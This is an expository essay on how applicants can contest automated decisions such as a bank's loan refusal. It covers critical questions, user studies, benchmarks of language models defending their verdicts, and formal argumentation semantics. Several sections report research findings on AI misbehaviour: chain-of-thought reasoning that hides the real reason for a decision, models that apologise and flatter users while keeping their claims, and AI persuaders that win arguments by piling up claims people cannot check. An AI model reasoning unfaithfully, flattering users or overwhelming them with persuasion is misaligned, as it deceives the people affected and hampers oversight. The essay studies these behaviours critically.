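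Six spine specialists looked at the prototype and gave interviews. They generally thought the questions would do little to help them reflect. They already routinely considered some of the factors, such as previous surgery, and thought others, such as the patient's age, were less important. A teacher-training version might have the same problem, since one education researcher said the sample questions resembled those teachers already ask themselves. The specialists did think the questions could be useful as reminders at the end of a long day, as prompts for talking to patients, and as a way for novices to learn how the software behaves.

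This negative result concerns perceived usefulness and comes from only six people. Experts are often poor judges of what they overlook, so the questions might have improved the specialists' decisions without their noticing, or the specialists might be right. The interviews can't show which is true, because nobody compared treatment decisions made with and without the questions.

The specialists' criteria for a good question apply to lending better than their verdict does. They wanted questions that fit the context, go beyond standard reasoning, come at the right time, are not too demanding, and can be answered and acted on. "Were any of your breaks parental leave?" meets all of these criteria for the applicant, who can answer in a word and prove it with a letter. She cannot answer "How reliable is the model?", however important that question is.

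The prototype's questions were fixed in advance. To generate new ones, Fischer and colleagues gave a language model the prediction and a list of the features for and against it. A few of the questions mentioned variables missing from the data, such as haemoglobin levels. Such a question would merely annoy a clinician who knows the file, but an applicant asked about a debt she doesn't have might reasonably conclude that the bank had mixed up her records, and use her challenge to dispute a mistake the bank never made.

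### Measuring the right thing

*Supporting Reflection and Forward Looking Reasoning* (Fischer, 2026), a workshop poster, describes a planned next study that still lacks a suitable decision task. The group is most interested in decisions with no known right answer, which makes accuracy hard to score. *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* (Fischer and Schraffenberger) proposes measuring the process of deciding instead. Fischer and Schraffenberger argue that a good decision is one for which the person can give justified reasons of their own. Brain recordings and pupil measurements are too cumbersome for routine use, so they suggest a questionnaire with items on whether the system helped the user compare options or evaluate a recommendation. They have not yet validated it.

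Such a questionnaire would be cheap, but its results could be misleading. The 2025 taxonomy paper describes a study by Federico Cabitza and colleagues in which doctors saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. The doctors valued the chance to reflect and were more confident in their final decisions, so they would have rated the system as helpful, even though their accuracy barely improved.

The same gap affects attempts to measure contestability directly. *CHORAL* (2026), a system that uses several AI agents to make prognoses from patients' own health data, includes a clinician questionnaire on "contestability support". On one item, clinicians rate on a seven-point scale whether they could identify which evidence to challenge if they disagreed with the system. This rating is useful for evaluating an interface, but a clinician could give the top rating and still miss an error in the patient's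 data.

Studies that measure behaviour have had mixed results. In one experiment covered by Fischer and colleagues' review of earlier trials, showing explanations late, on request, or only after the person had decided reduced overreliance on AI recommendations but did not eliminate it. The review also cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which explanations did not significantly improve joint decisions by people and machines. Questions therefore need only a modest benefit to outperform ordinary explanations. Microsoft nevertheless warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises developers to test them with a system's actual users.

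### Learning to ask the questions

The software supplied the questions in all of these studies, but two classroom studies examined what happens when people learn to ask them. In *Critical Questions and Argument Stratagems* (2011), Michael Nussbaum and Ordene Edwards worked with seventh-grade pupils who discussed and wrote about current issues over several months. The pupils used a diagram with space for arguments on both sides, and critical questions prompted them to weigh the two sides or look for a compromise. With this support, they became better at combining both sides in a single argument, which young writers often fail to do.

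In *Teaching Critical Questions About Argumentation Through the Revising Process*, Yi Song and Ralph Ferretti (2013) compared three groups of college students who revised argumentative essays. One group learned to ask and answer the critical questions for particular argumentation schemes, one learned to use the schemes to support their own position, and one received neither kind of instruction. The group that learned the questions wrote better essays than the other two, with more counterarguments and more replies to them.

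This is the most direct evidence that Walton-style questions change how people argue. It also suggests that the skill takes teaching and practice. Someone whose bank has refused her a loan has no teacher and no time for a term of lessons, and she may contest only one such decision in her life. Training makes more sense for case workers, ombudsman staff and auditors, who would use it every week, while the applicant needs a question that is already written for her.

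The essays also differ from the applicant's task because a student can get credit for writing down a counterargument she thinks of. Thoughtful objections to credit scoring in general would improve an essay, but they wouldn't reverse the bank's refusal. For that, the applicant needs the particular objection that is true of her case and that the bank has to accept.

### Feeling fairly treated

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita, Tim Draws and colleagues asked 267 participants to imagine receiving a decision in a loan-approval scenario. They varied whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a chance to contest the decision. Explanations improved participants' view of how fairly the lender had informed them, and the chance to contest improved their view of how fair the procedure was. Both contributed to overall perceived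 fairness, but the study found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

The result supports giving the parental-leave applicant a way to object, since people evidently care about having one. Participants' comments also revealed a conflict between wanting lenders to consider personal circumstances and wanting them to treat everyone consistently. In her case, an exception for parental leave would take her circumstances into account, but it would be consistent only if the bank applied it to every parent.

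But perceived fairness doesn't measure how many errors the process corrects. Suppose two banks each wrongly refuse 20 people. The first offers a clear appeal form, thanks everyone who uses it and upholds every refusal. The second has no appeal form but quietly rechecks its refusals and reverses 15. Customers might well rate the first bank's procedure as fairer. A pleasant appeal could even reduce corrections, if people who feel heard are less likely to go to a regulator.

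The opposite mismatch is also possible. Critical questions might help the applicant find the error but leave her angrier, because she now knows that the bank never asked why she was away. An institution that judged the questions by customer satisfaction would drop the version that helped applicants find errors.

### A trial with people who have something to lose

Danry's participants, the medical students, the spine specialists and the essay writers all differ from the applicant in what they know and what they want. Clinicians and students judge a case from outside and lose nothing personally if they agree with a bad recommendation. The applicant knows facts that are not in the file and has a strong motive to use them, which should make questions more useful to her than to a specialist. But she is also likely to see faults in a sound refusal. None of these experiments gave scheme-based questions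 to people contesting a decision about themselves, so we can't confidently conclude from them that such questions would or wouldn't help her.

A suitable trial could start with a simulation that has real money at stake. Participants would submit their own work histories to qualify for a well-paid task, and a rule-based system would refuse some of them. The researchers would plant an error in half the refusals, such as a wrong entry, an ignored exception or a rule that contradicts the published policy, and the rest would be correct. Anyone who successfully contested a wrong refusal would get the task. After the trial, the researchers would compensate everyone else who had been wrongly refused.

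All participants would get the same letter giving reasons for the refusal. One group would get a blank box for objections. A second would also get a general prompt, such as "Is there anything we should know about your case?", and a third would get three or four critical questions based on the scheme behind the refusal. The second group is needed to test whether the scheme questions help more than a general prompt. If they don't, the catalogue adds nothing for these users, and institutions could skip the work of applying it.

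The main result should be the share of wrongly refused people who identify the actual error. The researchers should also count how many people challenge correct refusals, and how often reviewers who don't know which version a person received reverse a decision. They should report time spent, drop-out and perceived fairness as separate measures, along with education, because better-educated users found the climate-policy platform easier. Many participants would paste the letter into a chatbot, as applicants now can at home, and the researchers should record this instead of forbidding it.

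A simulation would need a manageable number of participants. A comparison of two groups needs about 160 wrongly refused people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share who find the error, at the usual 5% significance level. Three groups would need 480 wrongly refused people, or 960 participants if half the refusals are wrong. In a real bank where one refusal in ten is wrong, the same study would need about 4,800 refusals. Independent reviewers would have to examine all of those files, including uncontested ones, because wrong refusals that applicants accept would otherwise go undetected.

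## Putting critical questions to a language model

Suppose the bank has a language model read each application, decide on it and write any refusal letter. The Liverpool tools offered only prepared replies, but the parental-leave applicant could ask this model anything and get a fluent answer within seconds. It is hard to tell how far to trust these answers, because a model can produce a convincing defence of a bad decision or reverse a good one as soon as somebody objects.

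### Testing whether a model can defend its verdict

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, a September 2026 paper by Daan Henselmans, Derck Prinzhorn and Arno Libert of the Aithos Research Foundation in Amsterdam, is the most direct test of how models answer Walton-style questions. They took 200 moral dilemmas from the MoralChoice benchmark. Neither option in these dilemmas is clearly right, so they measured whether a model could defend whichever verdict it reached.

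Nine models took part. Seven of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reason in a separate channel before they answer. The other two, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, reasoned step by step because the prompt told them to. The researchers separated the *reasoning* that came before each verdict from the *justification* that the model presented to the reader, and put both through the same procedure:

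1. The model reads the dilemma and gives its verdict.
2. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, picks the main argument scheme from a list of thirteen, with about 45 more in reserve. It rewords the scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The model under test answers the questions.
4. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the answers.

Starting from standard questions spares the judge from inventing its own, which Calvo Figueras and Agerri found difficult for models.

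The scoring criteria come from the philosopher Trudy Govier. Suppose the applicant asks whether any rule exempts parental leave, and the bank's model replies that the continuity rule applies to every applicant. The reply may be *acceptable*, meaning reasonable to believe. It is at least partly *relevant*, since a rule without exceptions would cover her too. But it is not *sufficient* grounds for refusing her, because it does not establish that no law or other policy exempts her. The judges mark each answer on each criterion as not met, partly met or fully met, then mark the whole defence the same way, and a single "not met" counts as a failure.

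Each model could contribute 800 scores, or "cells", because two judges scored two texts for each of 200 dilemmas. After the researchers excluded GPT-5.4's encrypted reasoning and a few refusals and parsing errors, 6,778 cells remained, of which 18.2% were failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8% of its cells and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%, and together they accounted for 67.8% of all failures. The other seven models failed in about 8% of theirs. Llama's result is partly due to formatting, because the model often left out the marker meant to separate its reasoning from its answer.

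The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and a person settled the 352 disagreements. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because most defences pass. Two judges who each failed 18.2% of defences at random would agree about 70% of the time, so the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.65.

The two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude, were also among the models tested. GPT-5.4 had the best result, with failures in 1% of its cells, and Claude had the worst. Neither result looks like favouritism. The judges almost never disagreed about GPT-5.4's failures, so Claude must have rated GPT-5.4 nearly as highly as GPT-5.4 rated itself. GPT-5.4 also found Claude's defences insufficient about as often as Claude did. However, the judges disagreed about at least one failure in 29% of Claude's defences, so a model's average is more reliable than the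 score for one defence, which is a problem for an applicant who has only one case.

### What the scores reward

For every model, fewer than 0.5% of answers failed on relevance. Nearly all the failures were answers that gave too little support for the verdict. A reviewer who checked only whether the bank's model had addressed the applicant's question would therefore pass almost anything it wrote.

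Defences with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong ones (a median of 738 words against 767), but they contained hedging words such as "may", "might" and "could" more often, about 13 times per thousand words against 9 in the rest. The models rarely contradicted themselves outright. Most of the low-scoring models' problems came from qualifying a claim after a question had challenged it.

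Henselmans and colleagues read this mostly as evasion, but they acknowledge that their scoring detects only that a claim has narrowed, not whether it should have. Suppose the applicant asks about exceptions, and one model replies, "Your breaks may have been parental leave, in which case the refusal could be wrong," while another replies, "The rule covers everyone with career breaks, and you had career breaks." The first reply is much more useful to her, but it would probably score worse because it leaves the refusal with less support. A bank that trained its model to do well on this test could end up with one that never concedes. It would be better to treat a concession as a reason to reopen the decision. The researchers searched the defences for phrases such as "you're right", but 96.7% contained none, so it is unclear from the data whether fair concessions lower the score.

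The dilemmas also differ from loan decisions. The judge's questions had to fit each case and could not introduce facts that the dilemma did not mention. This rule, like the guidelines of the question-writing benchmark, could exclude a question about parental leave. The people in a dilemma also cannot reply. Henselmans and colleagues call for tests in which an affected person takes part in the exchange and can accept or reject the model's concessions.

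### Stated reasons and real ones

For every model whose reasoning the researchers could score, the judge assigned different schemes to the reasoning and the justification in at least a fifth of the dilemmas, ranging from 20.5% for Gemini to 42% for Llama. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications. A bank's model might likewise use the continuity rule in its reasoning but justify the refusal as protecting the applicant from too much debt, so she would ask about her debts and nobody would examine the rule.

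Some of this mismatch is probably noise, because a single model assigned all the labels and even the people who labelled *Question Time* arguments often disagreed about schemes. Having the judge label the same text twice would show how much of the mismatch comes from the judge. But random mislabelling would not easily explain the drift towards consequences, since it should affect both texts alike.

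Even if the schemes matched, the stated reasoning might not have produced the verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets out four conditions for a faithful explanation. The stated steps must be causally relevant to the output, and the conclusion must depend on them. The explanation must also be complete and sound, roughly meaning that it leaves out nothing important and includes nothing false. A chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before answering, can meet these conditions without describing every internal computation.

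To test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, researchers often plant a hint in a question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. Newer models may mention them more often. Other experiments cut the reasoning short or remove steps. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on the missing part.

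Critical questions test the reasons a model gives, so they can't reveal a reason it leaves out. Suppose the bank's model refused the applicant because of her postcode but cited her career breaks in its explanation. She could ask every question in the rule scheme, get a good answer to each, and never learn about the postcode. The model also writes its answers after the decision, and they may be rationalisations too.

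Henselmans and colleagues argue that a model that merely imitated moral reasoning should break down when someone questions the specific steps of its argument. The models did not break down, and the researchers count this as evidence against the strong form of the claim that models only imitate such reasoning. But language models were trained on an enormous number of arguments and may simply be good at answering objections. Researchers could check by making each model defend a verdict it had not reached. If it scored just as well, the original test would be measuring its skill as an advocate. Henselmans and colleagues also note that the same models failed tests of coherence in their moral verdicts, so a model can defend a verdict without holding it consistently.

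The reasoning was slightly easier to defend than the justification, by about 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for nearly every criterion. This may be because a model defending its reasoning could see both texts, while a model defending its justification could see only the justification. Outsiders often have no access to the reasoning. GPT-5.4 returns it in encrypted form, and Claude and Gemini provide summaries that may misreport it. If the bank used one of these models, the applicant and any outside auditor could question only the public justification. Systems that compute their output from an explicit graph of arguments avoid part of this problem, because the arguments they show determine the result.

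### What changes when a user objects

An applicant who asks questions may also want to tell the model that it is wrong. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied how models respond to such objections. They put 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance to 14 models and followed each answer with standard objections at three levels of force, which produced 32,340 replies. The table lists their six types of objection, each with the critical question it most resembles.

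| Objection | Example | Closest critical question |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | "That's completely false." | Are the facts right? |
| Evidence | "That's baseless." | Does the claim rest on evidence? |
| Competence | "Your reasoning is flawed." | How credible is the source? |
| Established knowledge | "That contradicts standard interpretations." | Do other experts agree? |
| Role | "You're not qualified to advise on this." | Is this the source's field? |
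| Accountability | "That advice could cause real harm." | Does the action have bad side effects? |

The models kept their original claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. But 85% of replies validated the user with praise, agreement or an apology. Of the replies with an explicit apology, 58.7% left the claim unchanged. If a reply from the bank's model includes an apology to the applicant and describes parental leave as an important point, she still has to check whether the refusal has changed.

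The models were often right to keep the claim, since the objections contained no new evidence and about 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct. A model that drops a claim merely because someone insists would not help the applicant much, because the bank would have good reason to ignore its reversals. The share of replies that dropped the claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. These differences did not follow the models' general capability, so a bank would have to test the exact model it uses.

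The type of objection mattered most when the model had given advice. Challenging its evidence made it 9.4 percentage points more likely than average to keep its recommendation, while challenging its right to advise made it 6.7 points less likely. This may be because a model can answer a demand for evidence by giving more reasons, but can't become qualified by arguing. For the applicant, the result suggests that asking for evidence will often produce more arguments for the refusal. Including a letter from her employer might change the effect, but the study did not test objections that included evidence.

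When users objected to advice, the models referred them to an outside expert or source in 28.3% of replies, rising to 32.7% for finance, 49.4% for law and 57.3% for health. A loan applicant would benefit from being referred to a loan officer who can reverse the decision, but not from a suggestion to consult a financial adviser.

These figures depend on labels assigned by another language model. It agreed moderately with a human expert on what happened to the claim (kappa = 0.52), about as well as two human experts agreed with each other (0.54). Alnasser and colleagues also stopped after one objection, so their results don't show how the models behave when someone persists.

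### Arguing with a more persuasive opponent

The applicant may also change her own mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss political issues with either an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, and they could win cash bonuses. They moved people's views 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems moved views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

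Volume seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters.

People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

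A chatbot that defended the bank's refusal in this way could easily talk the applicant out of a valid challenge. In the experiments, the AI's persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, but by then she would probably have missed the deadline for an appeal.

The comparison has limits, because the applicant would be arguing about her own life rather than national policy. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points versus 7.0). But she knows very little about credit risk, and the bank's model could overwhelm her with claims about it that she can't check.

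Critical questions could help if they controlled the form of the reply. The bank could require its model to answer one question at a time, briefly, and to cite the entry in her record or the policy clause that supports each answer. Brevity alone would not be enough, because the AI that tied with the coached debaters was still about twice as persuasive as ordinary members of the public.

She could also use her own AI system to draft questions and check the bank's answers. That would reduce the imbalance, although Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever has access to the most capable systems may gain influence. Her use of AI would also expose the bank's human reviewer to persuasive text from both sides.

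### Asking the questions before the decision

The bank could make its model answer critical questions before it refuses anyone. Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024), in *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, designed a procedure in which a model questions its own plan for reaching an answer. The model first writes the plan, dividing its reasoning into premises and conclusions. It then answers eight general questions about the plan, such as whether evidence supports the premises and whether the logical links are valid. If at least seven answers are positive, it follows the plan and gives its final answer. Otherwise it starts again. After five failed attempts, five positive answers are enough, and after ten failed attempts the model follows its latest plan regardless.

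The researchers tested this on 40 reasoning and mathematics questions with five models from 2024. GPT-4o, one of the five, marked the answers out of ten. Scores rose by about 5% on average compared with the same models answering normally or with a simple instruction to think step by step. For two of the models, they also tested a version that kept the plan but left out the critical questions. Across both models and both subjects, the questions accounted for about half of the total gain. That half may partly reflect the chance to start again, since the version without the questions gave the models only one attempt.

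These models are now old, and the gain was small even then. The procedure also allows a plan to pass with one negative answer out of eight, which would be dangerous in a loan decision. If the only negative answer concerned the step from "career breaks" to "not continuously employed", the bank's model would still refuse the applicant. Castagna and colleagues also observed that the questions made a model more likely to choose a correct answer it could already produce, but never led it to a completely new one. If a model has no information about parental leave, the questions will not supply it.

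*TRACE*, a July 2026 proposal by Edward Chang and Emily Chang, would make the questioning visible to others. An AI agent would have to write a structured record before taking any action with lasting effects. The record sets out the claim, the argument scheme, the premises, the unstated assumptions that connect them, the evidence, the objections and the verdict. One of its measures is critical-question coverage:

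coverage = questions answered ÷ questions that apply

If six questions apply to a refusal and the record contains answers to five, coverage is 83%. Coverage is easy to compute, but it gives a decisive question no more weight than a trivial one, and form-letter answers could reach 100%. Chang and Chang pair it with a check on whether the record names the right scheme. They concede that their automatic checks confirm that the record is consistent but not that it is true, so an agent that made up evidence could pass them. Their proposal is a specification that they have not yet tested in use.

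The most useful part for the applicant is the "defer" verdict, which must name the missing evidence. Chang and Chang illustrate it with the argument that schools should fund music lessons because pupils who take them do better at maths. They provisionally accept the observed pattern, defer the claim that lessons cause the improvement, and reject the policy conclusion as it stands. The bank's argument divides in a similar way. Past applicants with career breaks may well have defaulted more often, but whether this applicant is a high risk could depend on why she was away. A record that listed the reason for her breaks as missing evidence would prompt the bank to ask her before deciding.

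Chang and Chang also require the agent to hold back an action if its record is incomplete. A gap could block either the refusal or the loan, depending on which one requires a complete record, so the bank would decide who bears the burden of proof when it configured the software.

### What an auditor could use now

An auditor who can run the bank's model can check its stated reasons. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be self-consistent, describes a suitable test. The auditor finds the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning, changes it in the application, and runs the model again. If the reasoning was right about that factor, the decision should change in the way the reasoning implies.

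Models can give different answers to the same input, so the auditor should run each version many times. She should also change factors that the model did not mention. Suppose she submits the parental-leave application in five versions, 50 times each, with these invented results:

| Version of the application | Refusals out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original | 46 |
| Career breaks removed | 45 |
| Breaks labelled as parental leave | 46 |
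| Savings doubled | 12 |
| Same facts, different wording | 47 |

In its refusal letter, the bank cites the applicant's career breaks, but removing them makes almost no difference, while doubling her savings usually reverses the decision. Writing to the bank about parental leave would therefore waste her time. She should ask whether the bank has her savings right and why its letter did not mention them.

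The test is easy to run, but it covers only the factors the auditor thinks to change. Some changes also alter more than one factor. For example, removing the breaks adds months of employment, which might matter separately. Even if a stated reason passes, it may be only one of several that influenced the decision.

The auditor could then adapt the Henselmans protocol, whose code is public, and use it on a sample of real refusals. Someone who knows lending should choose the schemes and add questions about facts missing from the file. The judge models should not come from the company that made the bank's model, and a person should read every defence that fails. She should count concessions separately and check whether the bank reopened those cases.

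Chang and Chang suggest guarding against persuasive writing by giving only the recorded evidence to a judge who took no part in the discussion, then comparing the judge's conclusion with the one the discussion reached. For a loan, a second reviewer would see the application, the employer's letter and the policy, but not the model's defence of the refusal. If this reviewer would have approved the loan, the bank should look again at what persuaded the first reviewer.

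All of this requires the bank to keep the version of the model that made the decision, its instructions, and the exact application it was given. If the bank has since switched to a newer model, the applicant's questions will go to a system that never processed her application.

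## Deciding which arguments stand

After the bank and the applicant have questioned each other, someone has to work out whether the argument for refusing the loan still stands. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the method that most formal argumentation builds on. It ignores the content of the arguments and uses only a list of which ones attack which.

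The loan dispute comes down to four arguments:

- (a) Refuse the loan, because her employment was not continuous.
- (b) The breaks were parental leave, which does not interrupt employment.
- (c) The employer's payroll lists the breaks as unpaid absence.
- (d) A letter from the employer says that the payroll is wrong.

Here (d) attacks (c), (c) attacks (b), and (b) attacks (a). Together, the arguments and attacks form an argumentation framework.

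### From a question to an attack

A framework contains only arguments, and a question is not yet an argument. Becker's *Some Critical Questions about Critical Questions* describes critical questions as possible counterarguments. For example, "Does another rule exempt parental leave?" can't defeat (a) until someone turns it into a claim such as (b).

The claim can attack the bank's argument in different places. Cramer and Guillaume, in *Directionality of Attacks in Natural Language Argumentation*, explain the three kinds of attack in ASPIC+, a prominent system for building arguments from rules:

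- *Undermining* contradicts a premise. The applicant says that her record is wrong and she had no breaks.
- *Rebuttal* contradicts a conclusion that the other side reached by a defeasible rule. She says that the bank should lend to her because she has repaid every earlier loan.
- *Undercutting* denies that the rule applies. She says that the continuity rule does not cover parental leave.

If the bank doesn't answer her question, the burden of proof determines whether (b) enters the framework. As in the Carneades model, a question is enough to defeat an assumption, but she needs evidence to establish an exception. The calculation of which arguments stand starts only after (b) has been admitted or left out.

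### Computing the outcome

Dung wanted to formalise an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". In his example, speakers from two countries at war each blame the other's government for blocking talks by refusing to recognise theirs. One speaker then calls the other's government a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. If nobody replies, that speaker wins.

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

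Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The *grounded extension* is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. To find it in a finite framework, start with the empty set and apply F until nothing changes:

- F(∅) = {d}, because nothing attacks (d).
- F({d}) = {b, d}, because (d) attacks (c), the only attacker of (b).
- F({b, d}) = {b, d}, so the process stops.

The grounded extension contains (b), which attacks (a), so the refusal falls. Without the employer's letter, the same steps give {a, c} and the refusal stands. The result flips each time someone adds an argument:

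| Arguments so far | Grounded extension | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| a | {a} | Stands |
| a, b | {b} | Falls |
| a, b, c | {a, c} | Stands |
| a, b, c, d | {b, d} | Falls |

In a chain like this, the side that makes the last argument wins, so the deadline for evidence can matter as much as the calculation. If the bank submits the payroll record on the final day and the applicant has no right of reply, she loses even though her employer would have corrected the record.

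Dung also defined two less cautious kinds of extension. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. In the loan dispute so far, {b, d} is the only extension of either kind. All three definitions give the same single extension in any finite framework whose attacks never form a circle, so the choice of semantics matters only when there is a circle. Two pieces of evidence that contradict each other are enough to create one.

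### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose the employer's letter says that the applicant was on parental leave but does not mention the payroll. The letter and the payroll now conflict, so (c) and (d) attack each other. Every argument has an attacker, so F(∅) and the grounded extension are both empty. There are two preferred extensions, {a, c} and {b, d}, and both are also stable. Someone could therefore consistently uphold the refusal by believing the payroll or reverse it by believing the letter.

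The bank still has to decide. It needs a rule for when an argument counts as accepted, and a burden of proof that says whose argument has to meet that rule. A *sceptical* rule requires the argument to be in every extension, while a *credulous* rule requires it to be in at least one. The framework is the same in every cell of this table:

| When an argument counts as accepted | Bank must establish (a) | Applicant must establish (b) |
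|---|---|---|
| In the grounded extension | Refusal falls | Refusal stands |
| In every preferred extension | Refusal falls | Refusal stands |
| In at least one preferred extension | Refusal stands | Refusal falls |

Three of the six policies uphold the refusal and three overturn it. Under the credulous rule, the burden of proof has almost no effect here, because either side can meet it with evidence that the other side contradicts. If a bank announced that it bore the burden of proof but used the credulous rule without saying so, it would still win every evenly balanced case.

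Grounded and preferred semantics can disagree even when the bank uses the sceptical rule. Suppose the applicant has two letters saying that the payroll is wrong. Her employer's letter dates the leave from January to June, but her former manager's letter dates it from March to August. The letters attack each other over the dates, and both attack (c). The grounded extension is empty again. Each letter belongs to its own preferred extension, and (b) is in both extensions. If she bears the burden of proof, she loses under grounded semantics and wins under preferred semantics.

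Researchers call this pattern floating reinstatement, and they disagree about whether to accept its conclusion. One argument for preferred semantics is that she was on leave whichever letter is right, but two witnesses who contradict each other may both be unreliable. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) quotes the philosopher John Horty, who informally asked people about his own example and found that most were suspicious of such a conclusion. For the loan, the preferred result seems more reasonable, since people often misremember dates but rarely invent a colleague's parental leave.

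Stable semantics is risky for appeals because some frameworks have no stable extension. This happens, for example, when each of three records discredits the next and the last discredits the first, because no conflict-free set of them attacks everything outside it. With no stable extensions, it is vacuously true that every stable extension contains a given argument, and also that every one rejects it. A program that applied the sceptical rule would therefore report that the refusal both stands and falls. *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (2026) examines paths through a framework to find when the two kinds of extension coincide. A bank can avoid the problem by using grounded or preferred semantics, which always give at least one extension, even if it is empty.

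### What the calculation takes as given

Someone has to decide which attacks to admit. Suppose the bank accepts that the applicant was on parental leave but insists that its policy counts leave as a break. Then (b) no longer attacks (a), and the grounded extension of the original chain becomes {a, b, d}, which means that the payroll was wrong and she was on leave, but the bank still refuses her. She loses despite winning every dispute about the facts, because the bank decided beforehand that they did not bear on its rule. An appeal therefore needs someone other than the bank to rule on whether (b) attacks (a), which is a question of law or policy that no semantics can settle.

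People can also disagree about the direction of an attack. Cramer and Guillaume tested how 27 students and 14 experts in formal argumentation judge it. The students read two arguments at a time and marked each as accepted, rejected or undecided, and Cramer and Guillaume inferred the direction from these answers. The experts marked the attacks directly. When two sources only contradicted each other, students treated the attack as mutual in 65% of their judgments and experts in 86%. When researchers wrote that their study corrected mistakes in an older one, students treated the attack as running only from the newer study to the older one in 83% of their judgments and experts in 89%.

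This suggests that the applicant should ask her employer to write that the payroll entry was a mistake, which would give her a one-way attack and a clear win. A letter saying only that she was on leave would leave her with a deadlock and a dispute about the burden of proof. We can only guess whether a bank's reviewers would read the letters as the students read scientific sources, but the stronger wording would do no harm if it is true.

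The framework also contains no measure of how good the evidence is. In ASPIC+, a rebuttal fails if the argument under attack ranks higher than the attacker, and the ranking comes from outside the system. The refusal stands if the bank ranks payroll records above letters, but not if it ranks letters higher. People disagree even about a simple principle such as preferring newer evidence. When two conflicting sources differed only in their date, 56% of the students' judgments let the newer one win, while 57% of the experts' still treated the attack as mutual. Weighted argument graphs replace the ranking with numbers, which someone also has to choose.

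Finally, software can build the arguments badly. Suppose the payroll records a resignation instead of unpaid absence. Under the program's two defeasible rules, a letter confirming parental leave normally means that someone was on leave, and a payroll entry for a resignation normally means that they resigned. Under its two strict rules, which allow no exceptions, anyone on parental leave is an employee, and anyone who has resigned is not.

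"She is an employee" and "she is not an employee" contradict each other, but neither argument can rebut the other, because an ASPIC+ rebuttal must target a conclusion reached by a defeasible rule and both of these come from strict rules. "On leave" and "resigned" do not formally contradict each other, so there is no attack there either. With no attacks in the framework, every semantics accepts all four conclusions, so the program outputs that she is both employed and not employed.

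In 2007, Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed three rationality postulates to rule out results of this kind:

- *Direct consistency:* the accepted conclusions do not contradict one another.
- *Closure:* the accepted conclusions include everything that follows from them by strict rules.
- *Indirect consistency:* applying the strict rules to the accepted conclusions never produces a contradiction.

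The usual remedy is to add the contrapositive of each strict rule, such as "anyone who is not an employee is not on parental leave". The payroll argument then implies that she was not on leave. This attacks the defeasible conclusion that she was, so the conflict shows up in the framework. An applicant cannot check whether a bank's software satisfies the postulates, but an auditor could test it with a few deliberately contradictory files.

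### Whether the computation is too hard

Theorists have classified how quickly the work can grow with the number of arguments:

| Question about a finite framework | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is the argument in the grounded extension? | Polynomial time |
| Is it in at least one preferred extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a stable extension? | NP-complete |
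| Is the argument in every stable extension? | coNP-complete |

If a problem can be solved in polynomial time, the work grows manageably with the size of the input. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most theorists believe that Π₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) extends these complexity questions to infinite frameworks, which are not needed for an appeal.

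Computing time matters little for an appeal about one loan. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) finds grounded extensions by the same repeated steps as above. For an appeal with 20 arguments, that takes at most 20 rounds over at most 400 attacks. Finding the preferred extensions by brute force would mean checking 2²⁰ sets, or about a million, which would take a computer seconds. Brute force becomes impractical at 60 arguments, but few people will make that many separate points about a loan.

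The number of arguments can still grow quickly if a program generates them from rules. If a conclusion takes ten steps and the rules allow two ways of making each step, the program can build 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arguments for the same conclusion. Software could handle that many more easily than the applicant, who can check a framework of four arguments by hand but not one of a thousand.

### Whether people reach the same verdicts

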